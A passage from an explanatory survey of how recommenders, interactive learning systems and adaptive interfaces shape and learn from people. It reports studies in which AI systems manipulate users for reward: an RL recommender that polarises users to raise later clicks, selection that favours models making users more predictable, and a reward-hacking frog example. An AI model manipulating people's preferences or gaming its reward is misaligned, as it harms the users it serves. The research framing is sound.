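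true chance of a click = σ(s) + γ · a(s) · r(s), where r(s) = 2.33 · s · e^(−s²)

γ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how easily the user is influenced. The factor a(s) is the smaller of σ(s) and 1 − σ(s), and it keeps the result between 0 and 1. The shift is largest when the user has a mild opinion and almost disappears when the opinion is strong.

The system then corrects its vector to reduce the gap between its predictions and the user's clicks. If f(x) is the chance that it shows item x, and η is the size of its corrections, the average update is:

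uₜ₊₁ = uₜ + η Σ f(x) · γ · a(s) · r(s) · x

If a system has one scale and one item at 1, with u = 0.5, γ = 0.5 and η = 1, it predicts that Ana will click 62% of the time, but she clicks 79% of the time. The system raises u to 0.67 and predicts 66%, but by then she clicks 83% of the time. By the time u reaches 2, the gap between the prediction and her click rate is only about half a percentage point, and u grows very slowly. If u had started at −0.5, the system would have predicted 38%, she would have clicked 21% of the time, and the system would have lowered u instead.

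Kalimeris and colleagues prove that if the items vary along every scale and recommendations have some influence (γ is not zero), the updates stop only when u is exactly zero, where the system predicts a 50% chance of a click on every item. From any other starting point, the vector gets longer at every step. They do not prove how fast it grows, and in this example the growth soon becomes negligible.

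The proof also assumes that people always move further in the direction of the system's prediction. Someone who tires of an item after seeing it often would behave differently. In simulations, users who were easier to influence changed faster, and a larger β concentrated recommendations sooner on items the system had initially expected the user to like. Making smaller corrections over time slowed both processes, but it would also make a recommender slower to follow real changes in taste.

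The paper includes a three-week experiment on Facebook with about 37,000 people in each of two groups. For at least a week beforehand, more than a quarter of the videos these people saw had probably contained borderline nudity. For one group, Facebook multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1. This group saw fewer of them, and its overall interaction with content rose by up to 2%. Apparently, people had been getting more of these videos than was best even for engagement. But Facebook changed which videos people were shown and measured their behaviour, so the experiment can't show whether the earlier recommendations had changed anyone's taste.

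### Gaining by making people easier to predict

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) points out that a recommender can become more accurate either by making better predictions or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict. For example, it might strengthen an interest they already have, or drive away people whose clicks are hard to predict.

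A system trained only to get the next click is not rewarded for changing how people will behave next week. But some companies train recommenders with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise its total reward over many steps. Such a system may give up some clicks now to get more later.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) demonstrated this in a simulation. The system recommended 30 political articles to each user, one at a time, from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user initially clicked on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. The researchers assumed that articles from the opposing side make people more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. They based this on studies in which exposure to opposing views increased polarisation.

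The system learned to start by identifying which side a user was on. For roughly the next quarter of the session, it mostly recommended articles from the opposing side, although users rarely clicked on them. It then switched to articles from the user's own side, which now got more clicks. It used this strategy on four of the five types of user, all but the centrist.

The strategy gives up some clicks early to gain more later. Showing the left-wing user a right-wing article instead of a left-wing one loses 0.3 clicks on average. If eight such articles were enough to raise the user's click rate on left-wing articles from 40% to 75%, the system would lose 2.4 clicks and then gain 0.35 for each left-wing article it showed. After seven of those, it would have gained more clicks than it lost.

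Kasirzadeh and Evans call this user tampering. The algorithm contained no rule about polarisation and found the strategy by trial and error. The simulation shows that a standard algorithm can find such a strategy if one exists, but not that real users respond this way or that a commercial recommender could find the strategy with millions of items and much noisier user behaviour.

Training a system only on the next click may not remove the problem. Krueger and colleagues simulated a news site on which seeing an article always increased a user's interest in its topic. They trained 20 recommenders to predict only the current click, but after every ten steps they replaced the least accurate fifth with copies of the most accurate. These recommenders became accurate sooner than ones trained without this selection, and their users' interests changed faster and further. The selection favoured recommenders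 that had made their users easier to predict, although none had been trained to do so. Companies also tend to keep whichever version performs best in a live test, which could have a similar effect.

### Estimating shifts before release

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose that companies estimate how a new recommender would change people's preferences before releasing it. Their method starts by training a model on records of what people saw and chose. The model estimates a person's current preferences and uses them, together with the menu, to predict the next choice, much as in the example of Ana's home screen. To simulate a new recommender, the method generates a menu from that recommender, predicts the user's choice, updates the estimated preferences, and repeats.

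The next problem is deciding which changes are unwanted. Carroll and colleagues do not try to define these directly. They compare a person's simulated preferences with the person's initial preferences and with those the person would have developed from random recommendations, which stand in for having no recommender. They then train the recommender to choose items that score well by all three sets of preferences:

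reward = value(current) + ν₁ · value(initial) + ν₂ · value(random)

The constants ν₁ and ν₂ set how much the two comparisons count. The researchers tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they could observe:

| What the recommender maximised | Value by current preferences | Value by initial preferences | Value by preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
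| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term engagement, with both comparisons | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The second recommender got the most engagement by changing people until they liked items that would have been worthless to them at the start. Adding the comparisons prevented most of this change but reduced engagement by 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but a company might disagree. The results were similar when the recommender used preferences estimated from users' choices.

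The researchers had designed the simulation so that some preferences were easier to satisfy than others. With real users, a company could check the model's predictions of what people choose, but not its estimates of what they prefer. The method also penalises changes that people welcome. If Ana came to love documentaries through her service and was glad of it, the method could still penalise the recommender for her new taste.

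### Whose preferences should count?

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies how to judge a system that can change what its user wants. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see them, but seeing them would make him a believer who wants to see more. Showing them scores −100 the first time and +100 each time after that, judged by what Bob wants at the time. Over three or more steps, a system that maximises the total score will therefore turn him into a conspiracy theorist.

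The numbers alone don't show that this is wrong. They could equally describe someone who hates the first piano lesson and comes to love playing. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of judging such a system and find problems with all of them:

| Preferences used to judge the system | Problem |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | Rewards changing people so that they are easier to satisfy |
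| Those the person has at the end | Ignores any objections the person had before the change |
| Those the person had at the start | Can prevent people from changing their minds, or serve goals they no longer have |
| Those the person would have had without the system | Gives no credit for helping people improve on that course, and may still reward unwanted influence |
| Those at each moment, with no influence allowed | Often leaves the system with nothing useful to do |
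| Those at each moment, looking only one step ahead | Can reward clickbait, which gets clicks now and loses trust later |
| One set that somebody has chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every set the person could come to have | Allows only actions that none of them rates worse than doing nothing |

Recommenders trained to maximise long-term engagement come closest to the method in the first row. Using the preferences someone had at the start isn't necessarily safer. The paper gives a counterexample, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life. A system that served his original ambition would push him to become a poet and keep him writing even though it made him miserable. The method in the last row avoids both outcomes, but in Bob's case it allows the system to do nothing at all.

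Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no general formula for the best behaviour when preferences can change. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people often help one another in acceptable ways without such a formula. Even if designers could measure perfectly how a recommender changes people, they would have to decide which changes are acceptable.

### Ratings that follow the prediction

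The earliest experiments on whether recommenders influence real people were about ratings. In *Is seeing believing?* (2003), Cosley, Lam and colleagues asked people to re-rate films. People were fairly consistent when they saw no prediction, but when they saw one, their ratings moved towards it, whether or not it was accurate.

People could also tell when a system manipulated its predictions. In Innovations Report's *Good ratings gone bad*, Joseph Konstan, one of the researchers, says a system that gives false predictions can gain some influence in the short term but loses users' trust in the long term.

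In two of the three laboratory experiments in *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013), people rated television programmes immediately after watching them, and the predicted ratings they were shown still influenced their own. Rating the programmes immediately made people less likely to use the prediction to fill in what they had forgotten, as those who rate a film from memory may do.

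Psychologists call this kind of influence anchoring. It can change the rating people report, but their enjoyment may stay the same. Someone who can't decide between three and four stars may take a displayed 4 as a hint. Better evidence of a change in preference would be people later choosing different programmes when no predictions were on the screen.

Anchoring also makes recommenders look more accurate than they are. Suppose Ana would have given a film 3 stars, but she sees a prediction of 4 and gives it 3.5. The measured error is half a star instead of one, and the system then learns from the inflated rating.

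### Feeds and political attitudes

Larger experiments have tested whether feeds change political attitudes, which are easier to measure with standard survey questions than taste in posts or films. In one, academics worked with Meta to test chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. Gauthier and colleagues report that the change substantially altered the political content users saw but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or polarisation.

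In four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a video site built to resemble YouTube to recommend a politically slanted selection of videos to some people and a balanced one to others. This brief exposure had limited effects on people's views about policy.

In the experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues, the algorithm did affect people's political views, but only when they switched it on. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, 25.2% of those who switched to the algorithm considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who didn't switch. A combined measure of views on policy and current events moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Party identification and hostility towards the other party did not change significantly.

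The algorithm showed users a different mix of posts. About 17% of the posts it selected were conservative, compared with 15% in the chronological feed, and 11% came from news organisations, compared with 27% in the chronological feed.

People who switched from the algorithm to the chronological feed showed no significant change in their political views. This may be partly because the algorithm leads people to follow new accounts, which they keep following and seeing after they turn it off. Gauthier and colleagues checked what people who had switched the algorithm on would have seen in a chronological feed at the end of the experiment. The share of posts from conservative accounts was nine percentage points higher than in the chronological feeds of people who had never switched. Turning the algorithm off therefore doesn't restore the feed people had before.

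This also changes how to interpret the Meta experiment. Its participants had already been using algorithmic feeds, so it tested whether a few months without the algorithm would undo any effects, not whether the algorithm had affected them. The two groups of X users may also differ in ways the researchers couldn't measure, because the algorithmic feed was the default and people had to choose the chronological one.

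None of these feed experiments directly measured whether people came to want different content. The closest measure is whom people followed on X. Those who switched the algorithm on were 3.7 percentage points more likely to follow conservative accounts. They may have become more interested in conservative posts, or the algorithm may have shown them accounts they would have liked anyway but had not come across.

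### From weeks to years

People use recommenders for years, but the X experiment lasted about seven weeks. If political views kept moving by 0.12 SD every seven weeks, they would shift by about 0.9 SD in a year, a very large change. If the effect came mostly from the first new accounts people followed, it might stay at 0.12 SD, or fade as people lost interest in those accounts. The researchers measured these views only once, at the end, so we can't tell from their data which of these would happen.

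Results that show no effect have a similar limitation. A precise estimate near zero after seven weeks is good evidence against a large, fast effect, but not against a slow one. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that party identification and hostility towards the other party may be too stable to change over such a short period.

A better test would randomly assign new users to different recommenders for several years and measure their preferences at regular intervals. At the end, the researchers would offer everyone the same items to see whether the groups still chose differently. Companies can run comparisons this long. Facebook tested its quality measures for two years, but the published result covers how active people were, not whether their tastes had changed.

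## What happens when people teach a model deliberately?

Ana's intentions should be easier to interpret from the examples she gives her photo classifier than from the films she watches, because the examples are meant to teach it. But experiments show that people often teach in ways the learning methods weren't designed for.

### One round of training in Crayons

Suppose Ana loads twenty photos into Crayons to build a classifier that finds hands. She paints over small parts of the first photo to label them as skin or background, and within seconds the program colours in its guess for the whole photo. She can adjust the transparency of her paint and the program's colouring to compare them with the photo underneath. She notices that the program has coloured the edge of a finger as background, so she labels some of that edge as skin and trains the classifier again. When the first photo looks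 right, she moves on to the next, where different lighting may reveal new mistakes.

In one-off labelling, people label all the examples before training, without knowing which ones the model will get wrong. If a classifier already gets 95% of pixels right, only one in twenty randomly chosen labels will correct a mistake. Ana can see the mistakes, so nearly every stroke can correct one. The program's output determines what she paints next, so this is also a feedback loop, but one she is trying to steer.

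Fails and Olsen also simplified their decision trees to speed up training. Training a tree requires choosing a value at which to split each feature, and checking every possible value is slow. Crayons checks only the middle fifth of the values, which produces a worse tree but lets the user start correcting it sooner.

Fails and Olsen tested their program with five people who had received brief training. Each person built four classifiers, working on each until it matched at least 98% of the pixels that the researchers had labelled by hand. Finding a laser spot took 39 seconds on average, and finding skin took 5 minutes 20 seconds. People who painted less between rounds of training tended to finish sooner. Fails and Olsen estimated that writing such classifiers by hand could take days, weeks or months, but they didn't time programmers on the same tasks. They measured accuracy on the training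 images, so the test doesn't show how well the classifiers would work on new ones.

The person may change during training too. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) describes Wekinator, a program that musicians train to turn gestures into sounds. Students using it learned to give clearer examples, and some changed their goals to suit what the program could do. A professional cellist discovered that her bowing was less precise than she had thought. So when a user ends up satisfied with a model, it may be partly because the user has adapted to it.

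### More than labels

A label gives the right answer but not the reason for it. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of Alice, who wants her email program to sort messages into folders. She puts a message from Bob about hockey in her sports folder. The program might then file all messages about hockey there, or all messages from Bob. Alice could correct this by sorting more messages, but she might not have enough examples until after the hockey season.

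People offer reasons if they get the chance. In a study by Stumpf and others that Amershi and colleagues describe, participants saw paper mock-ups of an email classifier's explanations and could suggest corrections in any form they liked. They made about 500 suggestions, including new features for the classifier to use, changes to the importance of existing ones, and different ways to extract information from the text.

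Some recommenders can use this kind of correction. Vig, Sen and Riedl let MovieLens users respond to a film with requests such as "like this, but less violent", using tags that other users had given to films. In their study, 89% of participants liked the feature and 79% wanted the site to keep it. These figures don't show whether participants found better films.

People also want some say in when they teach. In active learning, the program asks people to label the examples likely to improve it most. This can reduce the number of labels it needs. But when Cakmak and others had people teach a robot this way, participants found the constant questions annoying, and some said they stopped paying attention to what they were teaching. The robot learned just as fast when it asked only some of the time, and people preferred to decide when it could ask.

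Teachers make mistakes as well. Amershi and colleagues report that people trained better image classifiers in the same time when they could undo their changes and return to earlier versions. One participant said that without these options, "it felt a little like typing on a keyboard without a backspace key."

### Explanatory debugging

In explanatory debugging, a program explains each prediction, and the user can correct the explanation as well as the answer. Kulesza and colleagues built an email program, EluciDebug, that sorts messages into two folders and shows which words it uses as evidence. Users can add or remove words and drag a bar up or down to change how strongly a word counts towards each folder.

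The program uses a method called naive Bayes. For each folder, it multiplies the folder's share of the labelled messages by the probability of each word in the new message, and then picks the folder with the higher result. It estimates the probability of a word in a folder as:

(p + F) / (Σp + ΣF)

F is the number of times the word appears in the folder's labelled messages. p is an imaginary extra count, normally 1, that keeps words that haven't appeared yet from having a probability of zero. The sums cover all the words the program uses.

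Suppose the program uses ten words, which appear 90 times in total in each folder. "Puck" appears four times in the hockey folder and never in the baseball folder. Its probability is (1 + 4)/(10 + 90), or 0.05, for hockey and (1 + 0)/(10 + 90), or 0.01, for baseball. Seeing "puck" once in a message therefore multiplies the odds that it is about hockey rather than baseball by five. If the user drags the hockey bar up so that p, the number added to the word's count, rises from 1 to 6, the hockey probability becomes 10/105, or about 0.095, and the odds are multiplied by about 9.5 instead. The effect of p would normally shrink as the user labelled more messages, so EluciDebug increases p along with the counts.

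Kulesza and colleagues tested the program with 77 people who had little or no programming experience. Everyone had 30 minutes to make the program as accurate as possible, starting with five labelled messages about each sport and 1,185 unlabelled ones. Forty people used the full program, and the other 37 used a version that had no explanations and only let them label messages.

People in the first group labelled 47 messages on average, compared with 182 in the second, but also made about 61 changes to the words. Their classifiers were more accurate, with an average F1 score of 0.85 compared with 0.77. (F1 runs from 0 to 1, and is high only if the program finds most of the messages on a topic and is usually right when it assigns that topic.) Each action in the first group improved the score about twice as much as each action in the second. The first group also rated their version as slightly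 more helpful, and the study found no evidence that they found the task harder.

However, the comparison depended on the program's limited vocabulary. To keep the explanations manageable, EluciDebug started with only ten words, and people in the second group couldn't add any. When the researchers retrained both groups' classifiers on every word in the labelled messages, the second group's scored 0.94 and the first group's scored 0.87. Someone who can quickly label nearly 200 messages may therefore do better without explanations if the program can use all the words. Alice, who has few messages to label, would probably do better with explanations.

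The explanation group also scored 52% higher on a test of how the program made its predictions. But only this group had a list of important words like the one in the program during the test, so some of the difference may reflect what they could look up rather than what they had learned. Because the full version added both explanations and tools for changing words, the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

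### Concept evolution

Someone may not know exactly what belongs in their sports folder until they come across an invitation to a charity run. In *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014) use the term "concept evolution" for the way a person's idea of a category changes as they label examples of it.

*Better Machine Learning Through Data* (Amershi, 2016) reports a test in which nine machine learning experts labelled the same 200 web pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, they gave 81.7% of the pages the same label both times. If the changes were random, like the noise in film ratings, about as many pages should have moved into a category as out of it. For six of the nine experts, the changes were significantly lopsided, which suggests that their idea of the category had shifted.

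A model that perfectly reproduced an average expert's first set of labels would therefore appear wrong about 18% of the time when judged by the second set. More labels from the first session wouldn't help, and mixing labels from before and after the change would give the model contradictory examples.

Structured labelling makes these changes easier to handle. Suppose someone is sorting web pages into "cat" and "not cat", and isn't sure about a page that sells cat posters or one about lions. They can put each kind of page into a named group under their current best guess. If they later decide lions count as cats, they can move the whole group instead of searching for every page about lions. In a controlled study, people who used this method revised their labels more often and labelled more consistently than people who used ordinary labelling. More revisions can be a good sign, because they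 may mean people are applying their current idea of the category to earlier examples.

### Learning from praise

Instead of labelling examples, people can teach a program to act by praising or criticising what it does. One obvious method is to treat this feedback as a reward and use reinforcement learning to maximise the total. This method wrongly assumes that people give praise the way a game awards points.

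Amershi and colleagues describe experiments by Thomaz and Breazeal in which people taught a simulated cook to bake a cake. People dragged the mouse in one direction for praise and the other for criticism, and dragged it farther to give stronger feedback. They gave much more praise than criticism, a bias that Knox and Stone later found in their own experiments.

This bias can teach the wrong behaviour. Suppose a trainer is teaching a simulated frog to reach some water, and gives it +1 for each hop towards the water and −0.5 for each hop away. If the frog starts three hops from the water, going straight there earns 3 points and ends the task. Hopping back and forth earns 0.5 points for every two hops, which adds up to more than 3 points after more than twelve hops. A program that maximises its total reward would therefore learn to keep hopping back and forth instead of entering the water.

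Thomaz and Breazeal found another unexpected kind of feedback. People could attach feedback to a particular object, but the researchers had told them they couldn't use it to tell the cook what to do next. Some still praised objects they wanted the cook to pick up, such as an empty bowl. The program treated this guidance as a judgement of what the cook had already done. When the researchers added a way to give guidance, the cook learned significantly better.

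Knox and Stone (2008) introduced TAMER, which avoids the frog's problem by using only immediate feedback. After each action, the trainer can respond with praise or criticism. The program uses these responses to build a model, H(s, a), that predicts how much the trainer will approve of action a in situation s. It then chooses the action with the highest predicted approval. In the frog's case, the model predicts +1 for hopping towards the water and −0.5 for hopping away, so the frog hops towards the water.

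The program also has to work out which action the trainer is responding to. People typically take 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to react, and a robot may take many actions in that time. TAMER therefore divides the feedback among those actions.

In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009), people used a method called TAMER to train a program to play Tetris. By its third game, the program cleared more than 50 lines on average, a level it reached about ten times faster than the best programs that learned without a trainer. Knox and Stone asked the trainers for only about ten minutes of practice and fifteen minutes of training.

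*Deep TAMER* (2017) extended the method to a bowling video game by using a neural network to interpret the screen. Nine people each trained a program for 15 minutes, and all nine programs then played at least as well as their trainers. People can apparently recognise good moves in this game that they can't reliably make themselves.

### Learning from praise that fades

TAMER assumes that an action deserves the same feedback whenever the trainer sees it. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this by having online participants train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without walking on certain squares. In the first two rounds, some participants saw the dog cross the forbidden squares, some saw it take an unnecessarily long detour, and others saw it take the best route. In the third round, every dog took the detour.

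Participants rated each step from −50, for a mild electric shock, to +50, for praise and treats. The first step of the detour averaged +9.8 among people whose dog had previously crossed the forbidden squares, −18.3 among those who had already seen the detour twice, and −10.8 among those whose dog had been taking the best route. The rating therefore depended on whether the step improved on the dog's earlier behavior. Overall, these trainers were not especially positive, so the bias that Thomaz and Breazeal found may depend on the task.

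MacGlashan and colleagues model this kind of feedback with the advantage function:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is how well things will turn out if the learner takes action a in situation s and then behaves as usual. V(s) is how well they will turn out on average if it behaves as usual from the start. The difference is how much better or worse the action is than the learner's usual behaviour.

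Suppose crossing the forbidden squares is worth 0, the detour is worth 5 and the best route is worth 10. The feedback for the detour then depends on what the dog usually does:

| The dog's usual behaviour | Value of usual behaviour | Feedback for the detour |
|---|---:|---:|
| Crosses the forbidden squares | 0 | +5 |
| Crosses half the time, takes the detour half the time | 2.5 | +2.5 |
| Takes the detour | 5 | 0 |
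| Takes the best route | 10 | −5 |

The trainer praises the detour at first, gives less praise as the dog learns it, and stops once the detour is a habit. The model fits the experiment only partly. It predicts that people who had already seen the detour twice would give no feedback, but they gave clear criticism, perhaps because they expected the dog to keep improving.

COACH is a learning method based on this model. Each time the trainer responds, it changes the parameters that determine the learner's behaviour by:

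α · f · ∇ log π(a | s)

π(a | s) is the probability that the learner takes action a in situation s, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in which to change the parameters to make the action more likely. f is the feedback, and α sets the size of the change. Positive feedback makes the action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. A trainer can therefore stop praising a habit without weakening it.

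With TAMER, weak praise can undo earlier learning. Suppose the program predicts an approval of 6 for staying still and 4 for moving forward, so it stays still. The satisfied trainer gives it a single +1. If the program averages this with its earlier prediction, its estimate for staying still falls to 3.5, and it starts moving forward. MacGlashan and colleagues produced this failure with a real robot. A lot of rapid praise had taught the robot to stay still near a ball, but a single reward for staying still then made it drive forward.

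One of the researchers also used COACH to teach the robot five behaviours, such as following a ball, in less than two minutes each. With TAMER, the robot learned the three simpler behaviours but not the two that required combining skills. However, this researcher was the only trainer and deliberately used the teaching strategies that COACH was designed for.

MacGlashan and colleagues proved that COACH settles on a behaviour that small changes can't improve, if the feedback follows a suitable rule, such as the advantage function. But *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) shows that COACH can perform poorly with three plausible kinds of feedback, including one based on the advantage function. The paper also proves that a modified version, E-COACH, works for all three. This matters because we don't know in advance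 which kind of feedback a new trainer will give.

### Correcting a language model

Ana can correct her chatbot in ordinary language. If it suggests a recipe with bacon, she can write that she doesn't eat meat, but this affects next week's recipes only if the software stores it in memory. (Preference fine-tuning changes the model itself, but usually by using many people's judgements.)

Like Alice's list of words, a one-sentence rule can cover cases that would otherwise take many examples. An edit is more like a label. Suppose Ana cuts a draft email from 200 words to 80 and deletes the greeting. She may want all her emails to be shorter, or she may just have spoken to the recipient that morning. If the software turns her edit into a general rule without asking, it could make the same mistake as a program that files all of Bob's messages under sports. It could instead show her the proposed rule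 and let her correct it, much as in explanatory debugging.

Kulesza and colleagues recommend that users should be able to reverse their corrections, and that explanations should accurately describe how the program works. Chatbots can follow the first recommendation by letting users edit or delete stored notes, as Claude does. The second is much harder to follow. In EluciDebug, users can calculate what dragging a bar will do. A language model combines Ana's rule with everything else in its context through billions of parameters, so she can't calculate the rule's effect in advance. If she asks why the model ignored her rule, it will generate a new, plausible explanation that may not describe what produced the earlier reply.

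Ana's rules can also become outdated as her ideas change. If she asks for "short answers" while looking up quick facts and later uses the chatbot to study history, she may not want the rule to apply to both. A stored note that includes the original situation would make it easier to notice that the rule may no longer fit, just as named groups help people revise their labels.

### Small studies and short lessons

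Most of these experiments involved a few people, a narrow task and less than an hour of teaching. *Deep TAMER*'s method worked for all nine trainers, but a method that fails for one trainer in four would still succeed with all nine about 7.5% of the time. The explanatory debugging study had 77 participants, but they spent half an hour on a single task, separating hockey from baseball. A chatbot's user may want different rules for work, cooking and medical questions.

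The participants had also agreed to teach, and researchers had told many of them exactly what to aim for. Few people use the controls for correcting recommendations, so results from willing teachers may not apply to everyone else. The experts in the labelling study changed their minds about 18% of the pages in four weeks, and a chatbot may keep a user's instructions for years.

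## When do interfaces that adapt themselves help?

Few people want to spend half an hour teaching their software, so an adaptive interface changes itself based on how they use it. If Ana often inserts tables, her word processor might move that command to the top of its menu. But even if the prediction that she'll want it is correct, she now has to look for a command she used to find without thinking.

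### Direct control or delegation

*Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from debates about such programs at conferences that year. Ben Shneiderman defended direct manipulation, his term for interfaces in which people point at visible objects, see the effect almost at once and can reverse it. Pattie Maes defended software agents, which learn a user's habits and interests, keep running while the user does other things, and act without being told to.

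Shneiderman's best argument was that people notice things no designer has anticipated. He showed a display of 4,700 young offenders' cases, arranged by age and by how long officials took to decide on treatment. Some odd lines in the display looked like a bug, but clicking on them revealed groups of young people whom police had brought in on the same day, in the same county, for drug possession. It is hard to see how anyone could have programmed an agent to look for this. He also argued that people can take responsibility only for a system they can predict. In cockpits and nuclear control rooms, operators who are unsure what an automatic system will do tend to switch it off, even when it could help.

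Maes replied that a good display doesn't help with work people would rather not do at all. She wouldn't repair her own car even if it had a perfect interface for repairs. The web was too large and changed too quickly to lay out on a screen, and many of its new users had no training. People with too much to keep track of have to delegate, and she thought they would accept losing control over the details if the result was good enough. She chose tasks in which mistakes do little harm, such as suggesting a web page.

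Maes and Shneiderman ended up with fairly similar views. Maes said that agents complement direct manipulation, and imagined a version of Shneiderman's film browser that highlighted films the user might like. Shneiderman accepted adaptation "below the table", as when a car engine adjusts itself while the pedal keeps working the same way. They still disagreed about how much initiative software should take in the visible parts of the interface.

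### When should a program act on a guess?

Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, treats this as a decision under uncertainty. Suppose Ana opens an email that mentions lunch on Friday, and her email program has to decide whether to open her calendar. There are four possible outcomes. We can score them from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best:

| | Ana wants her calendar | Ana doesn't want it |
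|---|---:|---:|
| The program opens it | 1 | 0 |
| The program does nothing | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Doing nothing still scores 0.4 when she wants the calendar, because she can open it herself. Acting therefore gains 0.6 if the guess is right (1 − 0.4) and loses 0.9 if it is wrong (0.9 − 0). If p is the probability that she wants the calendar, acting is better on average when:

p × gain > (1 − p) × loss

Rearranging this gives the threshold:

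p > loss / (gain + loss)

Here the threshold is 0.9/(0.6 + 0.9), so the program should act only if the probability that Ana wants the calendar is above 60%. On a large screen, where an unwanted calendar covers nothing important, the loss might be only 0.3, and the threshold would fall to 33%. If Ana is concentrating on something else, an interruption does more harm, so the threshold rises.

The program can also ask her whether she wants the calendar. Suppose asking scores 0.8 if she does and 0.7 if she doesn't. With the scores in the table, asking beats doing nothing once p exceeds 33%, and acting beats asking only above 78%. When p is 60%, acting and doing nothing both score 0.6 on average, while asking scores 0.76.

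Horvitz built these choices into LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's Outlook email program. Its designers trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar, to estimate the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. If it couldn't identify a day and time, it displayed the most relevant week instead of guessing an hour. It waited longer before offering help with long messages, because users needed time to read them. Users could set the scores or thresholds themselves.

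The rule depends on accurate probabilities and scores. If the program estimates a probability of 70% when the true figure is 50%, it will open the calendar and score 0.5 on average, when doing nothing would have averaged 0.65. The calculation also covers only a single decision, but moving a command can affect every later attempt to find it.

### From Lumière to the Office Assistant

Microsoft's researchers had been working on this problem since 1993 in a project called Lumière, which Horvitz, Breese and colleagues (1998) describe in *The Lumière Project*. The researchers first tested whether human experts could advise people working on tasks in Excel by watching a copy of their screens from another room. The experts typed their advice without knowing what the tasks were, and the users believed it came from an experimental help system.

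The experts could often work out what someone was trying to do, but they were usually uncertain. Bad advice was harmful because users took it seriously and tried the features it mentioned. The experts then saw them using these features, concluded that the guess had been right, and gave more of the same advice. This is a feedback loop like the ones in recommenders, with a human expert in place of the algorithm. With experience, the experts became more cautious and began to phrase their advice conditionally ("if you are trying to do x, then...").

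The researchers then built a prototype for Excel. It looked for signs of difficulty, such as searching through several menus, pausing suddenly or undoing an action, and combined them to estimate which of about 40 problems the user had. It separately estimated the probability that the user would welcome help at that moment. If this probability passed a threshold, a small window appeared with a suggestion. A slider in the window let the user raise or lower the threshold. If the user ignored the window, it showed an apology and disappeared. The prototype also kept a lasting record of the tasks each person had mastered.

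In January 1997, Microsoft released the Office Assistant, a cartoon character based partly on this work. It covered far more problems than the prototype, up to thousands in each program, but it considered only a few recent actions, kept no lasting profile, and ignored the user's skill level. Most importantly, the part that estimated users' needs ran only when someone asked for help. Simpler rules determined when the character would appear with a tip. Horvitz recalls in *Lumiere Project*, a page on his website, that the researchers worried this would distract people.

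Microsoft's Office Assistant became notorious for unwanted interruptions, especially in the form of a paperclip. This is some evidence against offering help by simple rules, but little evidence about Horvitz's method for timing help, because Microsoft had left that method out. Horvitz's prototype might have annoyed people too.

### An experiment with three menus

Findlater and McGrenere (2004), in *A Comparison of Static, Adaptive, and Adaptable Menus*, tested an adaptive and an adaptable menu against a static one. Each menu had a top section for four commands, with the rest below. In the static menu, the top section always held the four commands the task would require most often. The adaptive menu started with the same four at the top, but a program could replace one after any selection, based on which commands the person had used often or recently. The adaptable menu's top section started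 empty, and people filled it themselves.

The 27 participants, all students, selected commands as a prompt named them. The researchers took the sequence from 20 weeks of an office administrator's work in Microsoft Word, but changed the names so that knowing Word wouldn't help. With each kind of menu, participants made the same 200 selections twice. They could customise the adaptable menu only in the break between the two rounds. These are the average times in seconds:

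| Menu | First round | Second round | Second round, for the 22 who customised properly |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Static | 327 | 307 | 302 |
| Adaptable | 411 | 319 | 301 |
| Adaptive | 354 | 332 | 327 |

In the second round, the adaptive menu was about 8% slower than the static one, a significant difference. People who customised the adaptable menu properly did as well with it as with the static one. But the static menu was unusually good, because the researchers had filled it knowing exactly what people would select, which a real designer doesn't know. In the first round, the top section of the adaptable menu was still empty, so it worked like an ordinary menu, and the adaptive menu was 14% faster. The adaptive menu was therefore slower than an ideal fixed arrangement but apparently faster than a menu with no such arrangement.

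Customising the adaptable menu took 142 seconds on average. Participants who did it properly saved 26 seconds per 200 selections compared with the adaptive menu, so they would need about 1,100 selections to make up the time customising took. Even so, 15 participants preferred the adaptable menu, 8 the adaptive one and 4 the static one. Fifteen found the adaptive menu the most frustrating, and only one found the adaptable menu the most frustrating.

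### Why a correct change can slow people down

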